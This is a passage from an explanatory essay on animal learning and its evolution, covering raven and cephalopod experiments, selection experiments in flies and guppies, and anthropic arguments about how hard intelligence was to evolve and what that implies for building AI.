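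The simulation also leaves out part of what the ravens did. Lind gave his simulated animals behaviours for taking an object and using it, but none for keeping it safe in between. The real ravens hid their stones and caps during the delay, which they had not done before. An associative account can be extended by assuming that ravens tend to hide whatever they value, but then a habit that evolved for storing food would partly explain their performance in a test meant to exclude it.

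Another difficulty is that some monkeys failed similar tasks. If conditioned reinforcement is enough, both monkeys and pigeons should succeed after sufficient practice. A simple test would be to train pigeons on 35 trades and then give them the ravens' test.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as flexible planning. Osvath and Kabadayi (2018), in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, defined it as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently sense, in areas where it has no predisposition. Lind points out that his simulated animals meet this definition, although they can't imagine anything. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, denies that the raven study demonstrated planning. Osvath and Kabadayi defended the study again in *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time* (2019), objecting to the description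 of their results in another theory of animals' sense of time. But *Great apes can defer exchange*, an earlier paper that Osvath co-wrote, concedes that apes trained heavily on one object may choose it because of that training.

*Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes an experiment that fits Lind's account well. Parrots chose between food and a token that they could trade for food. About half of the African grey parrots preferred the token even when the food they could trade it for had the same value as the food on offer. The researchers thought the parrots might have come to like the tokens, or trading, for their own sake.

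An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by changing the value of a reward after training. Suppose a raven learns that a stone leads to meat and a cap leads to cheese, and then eats meat until it wants no more. If it looks ahead to the outcome, it should switch to the cap at once, whereas if it relies on stored values, it should keep taking the stone until experience lowers the stone's value. A raven that switched at once would show an ability that Lind's model lacks, but not necessarily one that rats lack, since rats can pass simpler tests of this kind.

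The best evidence against Lind's model comes from jays. California scrub-jays and Eurasian jays can store a food they will want later even when they have just eaten their fill of it. Lind accepts that his model doesn't cover this, because it doesn't include hunger that changes over time. But these birds naturally store food, so this behaviour, which is the hardest to explain by simple associations, is also the most likely to depend on a specialised adaptation.

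### What Lind's learner needs from evolution

If Lind is right, the raven and ape results don't require a rare mental faculty. That favours the many-routes view, because a learner with two kinds of memory and a choice rule is easier to evolve than a mechanism for imagining the future.

But the simulated ravens started with a search that was already narrow. In each condition they had five behaviours to choose from and six things to notice, so there were at most 30 pairings to learn. A real raven could notice hundreds of things and act on each in dozens of ways. With 200 objects and 20 actions there are 4,000 pairings, and a bird that tried them at random would be unlikely to find the right sequence in a few dozen trials. Earlier experience narrows the search partly, since the real ravens had grown up around people and experiments. The rest of the narrowing has to come from priors, such as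 an interest in small hard objects, a tendency to pick them up, and a visual system that already separates a stone from its background.

Lind expects natural selection to have adjusted such priors in each species. He suggests looking for differences between species in range of behaviours, curiosity, motivation and what they attend to. This is close to the costly-priors view, but nothing in the model implies that the adjustments took a long search. Lind used the same learning rate and level of exploration for both ravens and apes. These values worked for both, which suggests that they need not be exact, but he did not report how far they could change before learning failed.

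The model is also consistent with the inheritance view. Most vertebrates and many invertebrates can learn in both of the ways that Lind combined, so ravens and apes could have inherited the whole learning rule, much as Byrnes proposes. In that case, only the priors that direct the rule would have evolved independently to produce their performance on these tests.

### Cephalopods: imitation, patience and memory

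The evidence on cephalopods is much more limited. It includes nothing comparable to the raven test battery, and no octopus has taken a memory test closely matched to one for monkeys. Many well-known claims rest on one study, one laboratory or a few animals. Ponte and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea of octopus consciousness, warn that observers sometimes misread cephalopod behaviour by interpreting it in human terms.

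In the most famous experiment, from 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to attack either a red or a white ball. Forty-four untrained octopuses watched them from neighbouring tanks for a few trials. When the observers later faced both balls, they usually attacked the same one as the octopus they had watched, although they received no reward. They learned faster by watching than the trained octopuses had by trial and error.

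Critics objected within a year. Octopuses mostly live alone and never meet their parents, so it is hard to see why selection would have favoured learning from others. Watching an attack may also just draw attention to one ball, a much simpler process than copying. Common octopuses are colour-blind, so they must have told the balls apart by brightness, and an existing preference for one ball could have affected the results. In 2000 Jean Boal and colleagues found that learning by observation did not explain why cuttlefish became better at catching prey.

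If the result is sound, it is evidence for general learning over specialised skills, because octopuses have so little use for social learning. An animal that learns from whatever predicts food or danger could learn from another octopus without a built-in prior for doing so. The shortage of independent replications is more serious because the finding would be so important.

Experiments on self-control are newer and better controlled. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues tested six cuttlefish in a tank with two transparent chambers. One held a piece of prawn, available immediately. The other held live shrimp, which the cuttlefish preferred, behind a door that opened after a delay. If a cuttlefish took the prawn, it lost the shrimp. The cuttlefish waited 50 to 130 seconds for the shrimp. When the shrimp was visible but the door never opened, they took the prawn, so they were not just slow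 to eat.

The same cuttlefish learned which of two markers signalled food, then had to relearn when the researchers swapped which one did. Those that learned faster also tended to wait longer, as some studies have found in humans and chimpanzees. But with only six animals, one or two could produce such a pattern.

These waits are similar to those of some birds. African grey parrots waited up to 50 seconds for better food to come round on a rotating disc. One grey parrot, Griffin, sometimes waited for 15 minutes when tested with tokens instead of visible nuts. Others gave up after two or three seconds when food piled up in front of them. Miller and colleagues found studies of delayed rewards in only eight species of corvids and parrots. The procedures varied too much for firm comparisons, and including cuttlefish does not solve that problem.

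Schnell's team also suggested that cuttlefish may have a specialised ability to wait for better food because their way of life already requires waiting. They spend most of their time camouflaged and motionless, and every hunt exposes them to predators. Lind would add that an animal can learn to wait, as it learns any other behaviour, if a reward follows. Neither explanation requires a general capacity for self-control.

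Source memory is the ability to recall how one acquired a memory. Pendleton and Clayton treat it as a component of episodic memory, the recollection of particular past events. In 2020 Christelle Jozet-Alves's group trained cuttlefish to indicate whether they had previously seen or smelled an item, and the animals could still do so after a delay. Other experiments have tested whether cuttlefish remember what they ate, where, and how long ago. A 2021 experiment with 24 cuttlefish, a large sample for this field, found that old animals did as well as young ones.

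Cuttlefish store more than a link between a signal and a reward. But their memory for which food will be where, and when, could still be an adaptation for foraging, since it is useful to any hunter whose prey comes and goes. Most of these results come from cuttlefish, whereas much of the evidence on anatomy and wiring comes from octopuses.

### Macphail's hypothesis and the case for special adaptations

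The psychologist Euan Macphail proposed in the 1980s that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in the mechanisms they have or in how well those mechanisms work. He argued that when one species fails a test that another passes, the cause may be a contextual variable, such as hunger, eyesight or the apparatus, rather than a difference in intelligence.

Colombo and Scarf (2020) reviewed the hypothesis after three decades of further experiments in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*. One of their examples is the concept of sameness. An animal sees a sample image and then must pick the one that matches it from a pair. If it has learned the general rule, it should succeed immediately with new images. Chimpanzees and monkeys did, while pigeons mostly seemed to memorise each arrangement.

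Two changes removed most of the difference. Researchers made the pigeons peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, which forced them to attend to it, and trained them with three images instead of two. Two images produce only 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 arrangements of sample, wrong answer and side, which a pigeon can memorise. Three produce 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, so the general rule becomes the easier solution. Pigeons trained this way applied the rule to new images about as well as monkeys did.

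Monkeys that had learned to select a list of images in a fixed order could then order any two items from it, but pigeons that had learned such a list seemed to know only the first and last items. But when researchers mixed a pair from the middle of a four-item list into the familiar task, instead of switching abruptly to pairs, all four pigeons ordered it correctly.

Colombo and Scarf accept half of Macphail's hypothesis. They find no kind of learning that one vertebrate species has and another lacks, but they find differences in degree. Monkeys usually need fewer trials, and they apply what they have learned to a wider range of new situations. A pigeon needs more help from the experimenter to show the same ability. In the wild nobody provides that help, so a difference in degree could matter a great deal to the animal.

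The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because there is always another possible contextual variable. Even if it is correct, it fits the inheritance view better than convergence, because vertebrates with the same mechanisms probably inherited them. Only cephalopods, which Macphail's claim does not cover, could then be an independent case.

The opposite view is that learning is a collection of specialised mechanisms, each evolved for one job. The psychologist Charles Gallistel has argued for it with examples such as the desert ant, which keeps a running total of its distance and direction from the nest as it searches for food, then heads straight home. This takes geometry, which the ant could not do just by linking signals with rewards. Gallistel expects other learning problems to have their own mechanisms too, just as eyes and ears have different structures. Birds that store food fit this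 view, since their hippocampus is larger relative to the rest of the forebrain than in birds that store little. So do rats, which readily connect illness with tastes but not with lights.

An animal may have both specialised skills and a general ability to learn. A crow, for example, may have a special memory for hidden food and also a broad ability to learn which actions lead to rewards, which it can use with bottle caps and coloured squares. Tests with these artificial objects are evidence for the broad ability, even if they don't show how it works.

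### Whether one general factor links an animal's abilities

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a single statistical factor, *g*, which accounts for about half of the variation in people's scores. If animals learn generally, individuals that are good at one task might be good at others too. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that sets of tests in mice and some birds have produced a factor resembling *g*.

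In a 2020 meta-analysis of such studies, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on pairs of cognitive tests. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 percent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). At that level, scores on one test account for only about 3 percent of the variation in scores on another. Poirier and colleagues concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is fairly weak.

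They also warned that the usual statistical method can make a general factor look stronger than it is. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes a common rule of thumb that a factor should explain more than 30 percent of the variation to count as *g*. If an experiment has five tests that each correlate at 0.185 with every other, the main factor explains (1 + 4 × 0.185) / 5 of the variation, or about 35 percent, which passes. With ten tests and the same correlations, it explains about 27 percent, which fails. Even with five unrelated tests, it would explain 20 percent.

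However, a weak factor doesn't mean that animals are specialists. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes differences within a population, not how general any one individual is. If every crow in an aviary were an equally good general learner, their scores would differ only by chance and no factor would appear. Conversely, animals with many separate skills could produce a strong factor if some were ill or afraid of the apparatus and so did badly at everything. To measure generality, researchers would need to train individual animals on one kind of problem and count how many fewer trials they then need to learn quite different ones.

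## How much natural selection it takes to improve learning or add a prior

The many-routes and costly-priors views differ most on how much selection it takes to produce an efficient learner. Biologists can't repeat the evolution of crows, but they have bred insects and fish for better learning, particular priors or larger brains, and counted how many generations it took.

### Fruit flies that evolved better learning

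The best-known experiment started with 2,000 wild fruit flies from Basel. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes how he and Tadeusz Kawecki arranged for flies that learned well to leave more offspring. In each generation, 150 flies from each of eight lines could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The flies then had six hours with fresh jellies without quinine. Mery and Kawecki bred the next generation from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had never been bitter. They alternated the bitter fruit each generation, so an inherited preference for either fruit was no help. They kept eight control lines in the same way, but without quinine.

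At the start, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From generation 15 on, the selected flies consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter. A generation lasted 14 days, so this took about seven months. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23 better learning gave the selected flies a 15 percent reproductive advantage over the controls under these conditions.

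The selected flies learned faster and remembered for longer. A single 45-minute exposure to bitter jelly changed their preference, whereas the controls needed three exposures to avoid pineapple and five to avoid orange. After long training both groups learned equally well, but the controls' preference had faded two hours later, while the selected flies still showed theirs after three. The selected flies also learned better when choosing between apple and tomato, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment, and when trained with sugar instead of bitter quinine. Selection had therefore improved learning beyond the specific task used to select the flies, although all these tests involved food.

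Other animals respond to selection about as quickly. Parasitic wasps in all four selected lines became better at linking a colour with a host within ten generations, according to *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*. Versace (2015), in *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics*, reviews similar results in rats and several insects and infers that natural populations already contain a lot of genetic variation in learning ability. In honeybees, for example, genetic differences accounted for 39 to 54 percent of the variation in one learned response.

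Faster learning in a test can also come from a changed prior. Robert Tryon bred one line of rats that made few errors in a maze and another that made many. In 1933, Isadore Krechevsky found that the first line relied mostly on spatial strategies, such as turning left or right, and the second on visual ones, such as choosing the darker path. Tryon's breeding may have changed what the rats attended to more than how well they learned.

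Versace also describes an experiment by Cressy and colleagues on flies in which a mutation had disabled *rutabaga*, a gene needed for normal learning about smells. The flies varied at only 23 other places in the genome. Selection restored their learning within a few generations, through the combined effects of variants at eight of those places. The three populations did not all recover through the same combination of genes, which fits the many-routes view, but the flies still had the rest of their learning machinery.

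### What better learning cost the flies

Flies can evolve better learning in seven months. One likely reason wild flies had not already done so is that better learning comes with a disadvantage. Mery put ten eggs from a line selected for better learning, or from a control line, in a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain and varied the amount of yeast. With plenty of food, larvae from the selected and control lines survived equally well. When food was short, larvae from the selected lines competed less successfully. Crossing the selected lines with one another did not remove this disadvantage, so inbreeding was probably not the cause.

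These larvae were at a disadvantage whether or not they ever learned anything. Using the ability was a further disadvantage, since flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies with nothing to learn. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports a trade-off with lifespan as well, with flies from long-lived lines learning almost 40 percent less well when young. Kawecki suggests in *Evolutionary ecology of learning* that such trade-offs could explain why fruit flies have not already evolved to learn as well as they could.

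These costs support Branwen's argument that general learning is rare because it is seldom worth its price, not because it is hard to evolve.

### When selection favours a prior

Biologists broadly agree that whether learning evolves depends on how predictable the environment is and how quickly it changes (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019, *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*). Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens had earlier turned this idea into the rule that learning should evolve when an animal's own experience is a more reliable guide than any fixed behaviour.

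Suppose a fly has to choose between two fruits, and only one is good for its young. The same fruit is the good one in 60 percent of generations, so a fly with an inherited preference for it chooses correctly 60 percent of the time. A fly can also learn which smell or colour to avoid. It chooses correctly 90 percent of the time if it learns about smell, but only 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, if it learns about colour.

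A fly with no bias towards either cue might give them equal weight and choose at random when they disagree. If the cues' errors are independent, both cues are right 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent of the time. They disagree 50 percent of the time, and the fly guesses correctly in half of those cases, so it chooses correctly 45 + 25 = 70 percent of the time. A fly that is prepared to learn about smell, and ignores colour, chooses correctly 90 percent of the time.

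The table shows how the best strategy changes with the conditions.

| How often the same fruit is good | Reliability of smell | Reliability of colour | Fixed preference | Learner using both cues | Learner prepared for smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

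A fixed preference works best when the world hardly changes or when experience teaches nothing useful. Prepared learning works best when the good fruit changes but the same cue identifies it for many generations. If both cues are equally reliable, preparation doesn't help, and if the reliable cue keeps changing, a fly prepared for the wrong one will do badly. An animal that can learn which cue to trust would do better in that case, but it would need more experience. Narrow priors should therefore be most common where the same cues have predicted food or danger for a long time, as tastes have for rats.

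Dunlap and Stephens tested both parts of this theory on flies. In the first experiment, described in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), they varied the reliability of experience and how often the best action stayed the same. After 30 generations, whether learning had evolved depended on the combination of the two. In the second, they varied the reliability of smell and colour separately. After 40 generations, flies learned better about the cue that had been reliable for their population than about the other.

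They published the second experiment in 2014. Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis that earlier explanations of why animals learn some things more easily than others were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", meaning people had made them up after the fact. The experiment is the most direct measurement we have of how much selection it takes to evolve a specific prior, and 40 generations is very few. But the flies could already smell, see colours and learn about both, so selection only had to change the balance between two existing abilities.

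### Guppies bred for larger brains

Brain size can change even faster. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues started with guppies descended from wild fish in Trinidad and bred three lines for large brains relative to body size and three for small ones. A fish's brain can be weighed only after its death, so they let each pair breed at least twice, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body size. The experiment started with 75 pairs in each of three populations, according to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*.

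Relative brain size differed by 9 percent between the large-brained and small-brained lines after two generations (*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*). The difference was 13.6 percent by the fourth generation (*On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*) and 15.4 percent in the fifth, when the large-brained fish also had 11.9 percent more neurons (*Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*).

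It is less clear whether the larger-brained fish learned better. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task in 2013, and the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer young. In another test, large-brained males were faster than small-brained ones at learning the way through a maze to reach a female (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014, *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*). But brain size did not predict learning strategies in a test of 96 seventh-generation females in which researchers repeatedly switched which choice brought food.

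Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the 2013 guppy result showed that larger brains improve learning, and *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defended it. The disagreement is hard to settle with a few tasks, because a fish can also do well because it is hungrier or less afraid of the apparatus. The guppies are strong evidence that selection can enlarge a brain quickly, but weaker evidence that a larger brain is better at general learning.

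### How learning can speed up the search for priors

Learning can also change how much natural selection it takes to evolve a prior. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that what animals learn during their lives can affect which genes selection favours, even though their offspring do not inherit the learning. This is now called the Baldwin effect.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this in a 1987 computer simulation. Each simulated animal had 20 switches in its brain, and only one combination of settings was useful. An animal with 19 correct settings did no better than one with none, so among animals with fixed settings, selection can't favor any of them until one happens to have all 20 right. The chance of that is about one in a million (2²⁰ combinations). Even then, mating with an ordinary partner would probably break up the combination in the next generation.

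Hinton and Nowlan therefore let some genes leave their switches open. On average, a quarter of an animal's switches were fixed correctly, a quarter wrongly, and half were open. During its life, the animal tried up to 1,000 random settings of its open switches, stopping if it found the right combination. The sooner it succeeded, the more offspring it was likely to have, up to 20 times as many as an animal that never succeeded.

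An animal could succeed only if none of its fixed switches was wrong. The chance of this was 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, so a population of 1,000 would start with about three such animals. One with ten open switches had 1,024 combinations to try and about a 62 percent chance of finding the right one in time. Fixing more switches correctly made success quicker and more likely:

| Open switches, with all the others correct | Combinations to try | Average breeding score (1 = never succeeds) |
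|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 18.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |

Because learning made partly correct settings useful, selection could favour a series of small improvements. Within a few dozen generations, wrong settings had nearly disappeared and correct ones had become much more common. Many switches stayed open, because animals that could learn the last few settings quickly had little to gain from inheriting them. Like real animals, they ended up relying on both innate settings and learning.

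The simulation answers one objection to Moravec's idea that evolution builds complicated things from separately useful parts, by showing that learning can make a part useful before the rest is in place. But Hinton and Nowlan made the task unusually favourable to learning. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, the animals recognised the right combination as soon as they found it, and each gene controlled exactly one switch. Mery notes that in later models with more general assumptions, learning sped up evolution only under very restricted conditions.

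Learning can also slow evolution down. Suppose one fly inherits a 60 percent chance of choosing the right fruit and another a 40 percent chance. If learning brings both up to 90 percent, they do equally well and selection can't favour the better inherited preference. If learning instead raises the first fly to 90 percent and the second only to 50, the gap doubles and selection acts faster. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference in Drosophila*, tested this on real flies by keeping the better fruit the same in every generation. They found that learning sped up the evolution of an innate preference in some conditions and slowed it down in others.

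### Evolving a network's starting point

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a Princeton modelling study published with its reviews in *eLife* in 2026, applies a similar idea to artificial neural networks. The researchers gave each network a set of starting connection strengths and trained it briefly on a task. They then selected the networks that did best after training and passed on their starting strengths, with small random changes, but not what they had learned.

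The evolved networks could not do the tasks without further training. One task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps, and the evolved network managed about five, no better than an untrained one. The other was to learn the attributes of various plants and animals. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 rounds of training on average, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Selection had given the evolved network a prior that helped it learn the task faster.

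One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that went through repeated short training and random changes without selection, to measure selection's contribution. The same reviewer thought it implausible that animals could inherit every connection strength, as Zador also argues from the size of the genome. Another reviewer said that the method closely resembled existing ones, including a 2020 algorithm, and that Hinton and Nowlan had already let animals inherit a starting point without inheriting what they learned.

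The study also provides little evidence about general learning, because the networks evolved and were tested on the same task. A reviewer suggested evolving them on many tasks and then testing them on one. The evolved networks needed fewer rounds of training on the same examples, but not necessarily fewer different examples.

### How many generations each lineage had

Dividing the time since two lineages split by the length of a generation gives a rough estimate of how many generations natural selection has had to act on each lineage. The generation times in this table are assumed round numbers, because nobody knows how long generations lasted in most extinct ancestors.

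| Lineage and period | Years | Assumed generation time | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds since the split from mammals | 320 million | 3 years | about 107 million |
| Mammals since the split from birds | 320 million | 2 to 4 years | 80 to 160 million |
| Octopuses since the split from vertebrates | at least 560 million | 1 to 2 years | at least 280 to 560 million |
| Crows and parrots during the latest rise in relative brain size | up to 23 million | 5 years | up to 4.6 million |

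The bird lineage had about seven million times as many generations as Mery's flies needed, but the number available is only an upper limit on the number birds needed. Suppose a hard discovery has a one in ten million chance of occurring in each generation, and an easy one has a one in a hundred thousand chance. Over 107 million generations, the chance of making the hard discovery at least once is 1 − e⁻¹⁰·⁷, or more than 99.99 percent, and the easy discovery is practically certain as well. The easy-learning view and the costly-priors view therefore both predict that birds would have succeeded by now, so their success is no reason to prefer either.

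The two views are easier to tell apart over a shorter period, such as roughly the last 23 million years. Ksepka and colleagues dated the peak in birds' relative brain size to this period. It spans about 4.6 million generations, which gives the hard discovery about a 37 percent chance of occurring in one lineage and about a 14 percent chance of occurring separately in both crows and parrots. The easy discovery would almost certainly occur in both. If their intelligence depended on something that evolved during this period, it was probably not a very hard discovery.

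The increase in size needed little time. Corvid brains grew to about one and a half times the size expected for their body size. If half the difference between the guppy lines came from an increase in the large-brained line, that line's relative brain size rose by about 1.4 percent a generation. At that pace, corvids would have needed about 30 generations. Selection could not sustain that pace for long, because the population would run short of useful genetic variation and the disadvantages of a larger brain would grow, but corvids had millions of generations. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in about three million years, or 120,000 generations of 25 years each.

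These dates have two weaknesses as evidence that little natural selection was needed. Biologists study crows and parrots because they turned out to be clever, and other birds had just as long to evolve. If 20 groups each had a 37 percent chance of making the hard discovery, about seven would have made it, so two successes would be no surprise. To correct for this, we would need to know how many groups would have benefited overall from a larger brain.

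The other weakness is that skulls show when brains grew, but not when learning rules or priors evolved. Crows and parrots may have enlarged a learning system that was already efficient, as the inheritance view holds. A supporter of the costly-priors view could also argue that most of the priors evolved slowly in earlier birds, before the latest brain growth began. The dates are mainly evidence against the idea that crows and parrots each needed a very long evolutionary search after they separated. We lack even this evidence for octopuses, because their soft brains almost never fossilise.

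### Improving a learner and evolving the first one

The selection experiments all began with animals that could already learn. Even Mery's control flies learned to avoid bitter fruit after enough training. The guppies changed quickly because selection acted on genetic variants already in the population rather than on new mutations. The experiments are good evidence that selection can improve an existing learner, or change its priors, in tens of generations. They don't show how long it took to evolve neurons that change with experience, or a signal that marks the arrival of a reward.

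Some neuroscientists think the first step to learning was small once neurons existed. Hollis and Guillette (2011), in *Associative Learning in Insects*, argue that the capacity for associative learning comes with any nervous system. They found evidence of it in every major insect group tested, and demonstrated it themselves in antlion larvae, which spend much of their time waiting for prey. On their account, models such as Dunlap and Stephens's may explain when selection suppresses learning in favour of fixed behaviour, rather than how learning first evolved.

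If they are right, simple associative learning took little natural selection beyond what it took to evolve a nervous system. But nobody had yet tested several insect groups, including earwigs and mayflies. All insects inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, so learning could be universal among them even if it was very hard to evolve the first time. Comb jellies would be a better test, because some biologists think their nervous system evolved separately from other animals' nervous systems. If comb jellies can learn associations, the ability probably evolves easily in any animal with neurons.

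## What the animal evidence implies about building efficient AI

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, might expect to produce it too. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both made versions of this argument. It assumes that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, but Shulman and Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that our own existence cannot establish this. Crows and octopuses are better evidence that it was not. They are also relevant to a newer dispute over why people learn from so much less data than AI models do.

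### Why crows are better evidence than our own ancestors

Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve will find that it did so on their own planet, in their own ancestry. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because planets without observers have no one to ask the question.

The observation selection effect applies to every step on the way to humans, including the first cells and the first neurons, but not to animals on other branches of the evolutionary tree. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with biological sonar. Humans could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find any. Bats and dolphins have it, so it is probably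 not that hard. The same reasoning applies to the intelligence of crows and octopuses, because humans could have evolved on a planet where no bird or mollusc solved new problems.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and the two main rules lead to different answers. Suppose a fair coin decides how many people exist, ten for heads or a thousand for tails, each in a numbered room. Someone learns that her room is among the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were picked at random from everyone who exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 percent are, so she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence is evidence for possibilities with more people in them. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which exactly cancels the first effect and leaves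 the odds even. Applied to evolution, self-indication favours easy intelligence by an enormous factor even without evidence from animals, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains far more observers. It also has consequences that many people reject. For example, anyone who gives any chance to an infinite number of observers like us must become certain that they exist. Under self-sampling, the evidence from other animals matters much more.

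### A worked example

A calculation shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that 20 lineages besides our own had a realistic opportunity to evolve flexible intelligence, and that each had a chance p of doing so, where p is 0.1 if intelligence is easy to evolve and 0.001 if it is hard. These numbers are invented. The chance that exactly k of the 20 succeed is C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k lineages from 20.

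| Origins besides our own | Chance if easy | Chance if hard | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 98% | Hard, by about 8 to 1 |
| One | 27% | 2% | Easy, by about 14 to 1 |
| Two | 29% | 0.02% | Easy, by about 1,500 to 1 |

If birds and octopuses both count as separate origins, the last row applies. If the experiments on octopuses are too few to show that they learn generally, only birds count and the second row applies. A sceptic who began by thinking the hard hypothesis 100 times as likely as the easy one would favour the easy one by about 15 to 1 after two extra origins, but would still favour the hard one by about 7 to 1 after only one.

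The result also depends on what "hard" means. If it means a chance of 0.01 per lineage instead of 0.001, two extra origins favour the easy hypothesis by only about 18 to 1. The evidence is strong against extreme difficulty but much weaker against moderate difficulty.

The calculation measures only how hard intelligence was to evolve after the lineages separated. Suppose that useful neurons evolve on one planet in a billion, and that each lineage with neurons then has a 0.1 chance of evolving intelligence. This hypothesis predicts the same number of clever lineages as the hypothesis that intelligence is easy to evolve, so counting clever lineages cannot distinguish the two.

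Birds and octopuses also provide evidence about different periods of evolution. Birds and mammals both inherited what evolved in early vertebrates before they split, so of the two, only octopuses can show whether those early steps were hard.

The count also doesn't show what each lineage had to evolve. A chance of 0.1 could be the chance of finding a good learning rule, of accumulating enough specific priors, or of having a way of life in which a large brain's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The 1,500-to-1 result is therefore compatible with both the many-routes and costly-priors views.

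### Shared luck and Lineweaver's objection

Shulman and Bostrom accept that different lineages may have inherited the same good luck. Extraordinary luck may have been needed to evolve nervous systems, or some obscure genetic mechanism in the ancestor of humans and octopuses that later made large brains possible. They compare this to the opsins and *PAX6* behind separately evolved eyes. They find a great hidden design difficulty somewhat more plausible in early neurons than in background conditions such as geology. Computer models of single neurons predict real ones well, but may still have subtle flaws that matter.

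The luck could also lie in the environment. Relative brain size in vertebrates seems to have changed little during the age of the dinosaurs and to have risen after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. If large brains required an extinction of the right severity, then ravens, elephants and humans all benefited from the same rare event. Octopuses would be a useful check, because the extinction may have affected life in the sea differently, but their brains leave almost no fossils.

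The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver takes the objection about shared ancestry much further in *Paleontological Tests* (2007), arguing that lineages cannot converge more than they first diverged. Animals that evolved eyes separately had been independent for about 500 million of life's roughly 4,000 million years, or 12 percent. For the rest, they were one lineage, accumulating the same genes and the same ways of switching them on and off, which he calls "toggle switches". Animals with the same limited set of switches will sometimes change in the same ways, so dolphins and humans could both evolve large brains without any general tendency for life to become more intelligent.

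By the same measure, birds and mammals have evolved independently for only about 8 percent of life's history, and octopuses and vertebrates for about 14 percent. These percentages make the objection look stronger than it is, because for most of the shared period the common ancestors were single cells without brains. The inherited switches may have made brains easier to enlarge, but no one has yet shown that they supplied the hard part of learning.

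Lineweaver's main target is the search for intelligent aliens, and his objection matters more there because aliens would share none of our genetic switches. Engineers don't have those switches either, but they can study the animals that do, and they already have artificial neurons whose connections change with experience. For AI, the question is whether the genetic tools animals inherited include something about learning that engineers have not yet reproduced.

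Lineweaver also objects to how people choose their evidence. Most animals' noses stayed about the same size over time, but someone who picks the elephant's trunk because it is the longest nose alive, and traces its history, will find noses growing steadily longer. Tracing the history of the human brain shows similar growth for the same reason, but he points out that relative brain size stayed flat in the great majority of lineages.

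Studying crows and octopuses avoids the mistake of looking only at our own ancestors, but these animals were still chosen because they are clever. To correct for this, we have to include the lineages that never became clever, and there may be far more than 20 of them. With 1,000 candidates, a chance of 0.1 each would predict about 100 clever lineages, so finding only two would be overwhelming evidence against a chance that high. A chance of 0.001 would fit well, and a typical planet like ours would still produce one clever lineage. Intelligence can therefore be common among such planets even if very few lineages evolve it. Many of the lineages that never became clever may also have had no use for a larger brain, in which case they were never candidates.

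### From crow-level to human-level intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom also warn that an animal can behave intelligently using a design that would not work at a larger scale. Chess programs beat every human player, but enlarging one would not make it a general reasoner. If a crow's brain has a similar limit, the evolution of the crow's intelligence is weak evidence about how to build human-level AI.

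Birds may have had little reason to grow larger brains. In an interview discussed below, Patel recounts Branwen and Shulman's suggestion that birds have the same kind of expandable learning system as primates but live in a way that penalises extra weight. The suggestion is hard to test because no flying bird has a human-sized brain.

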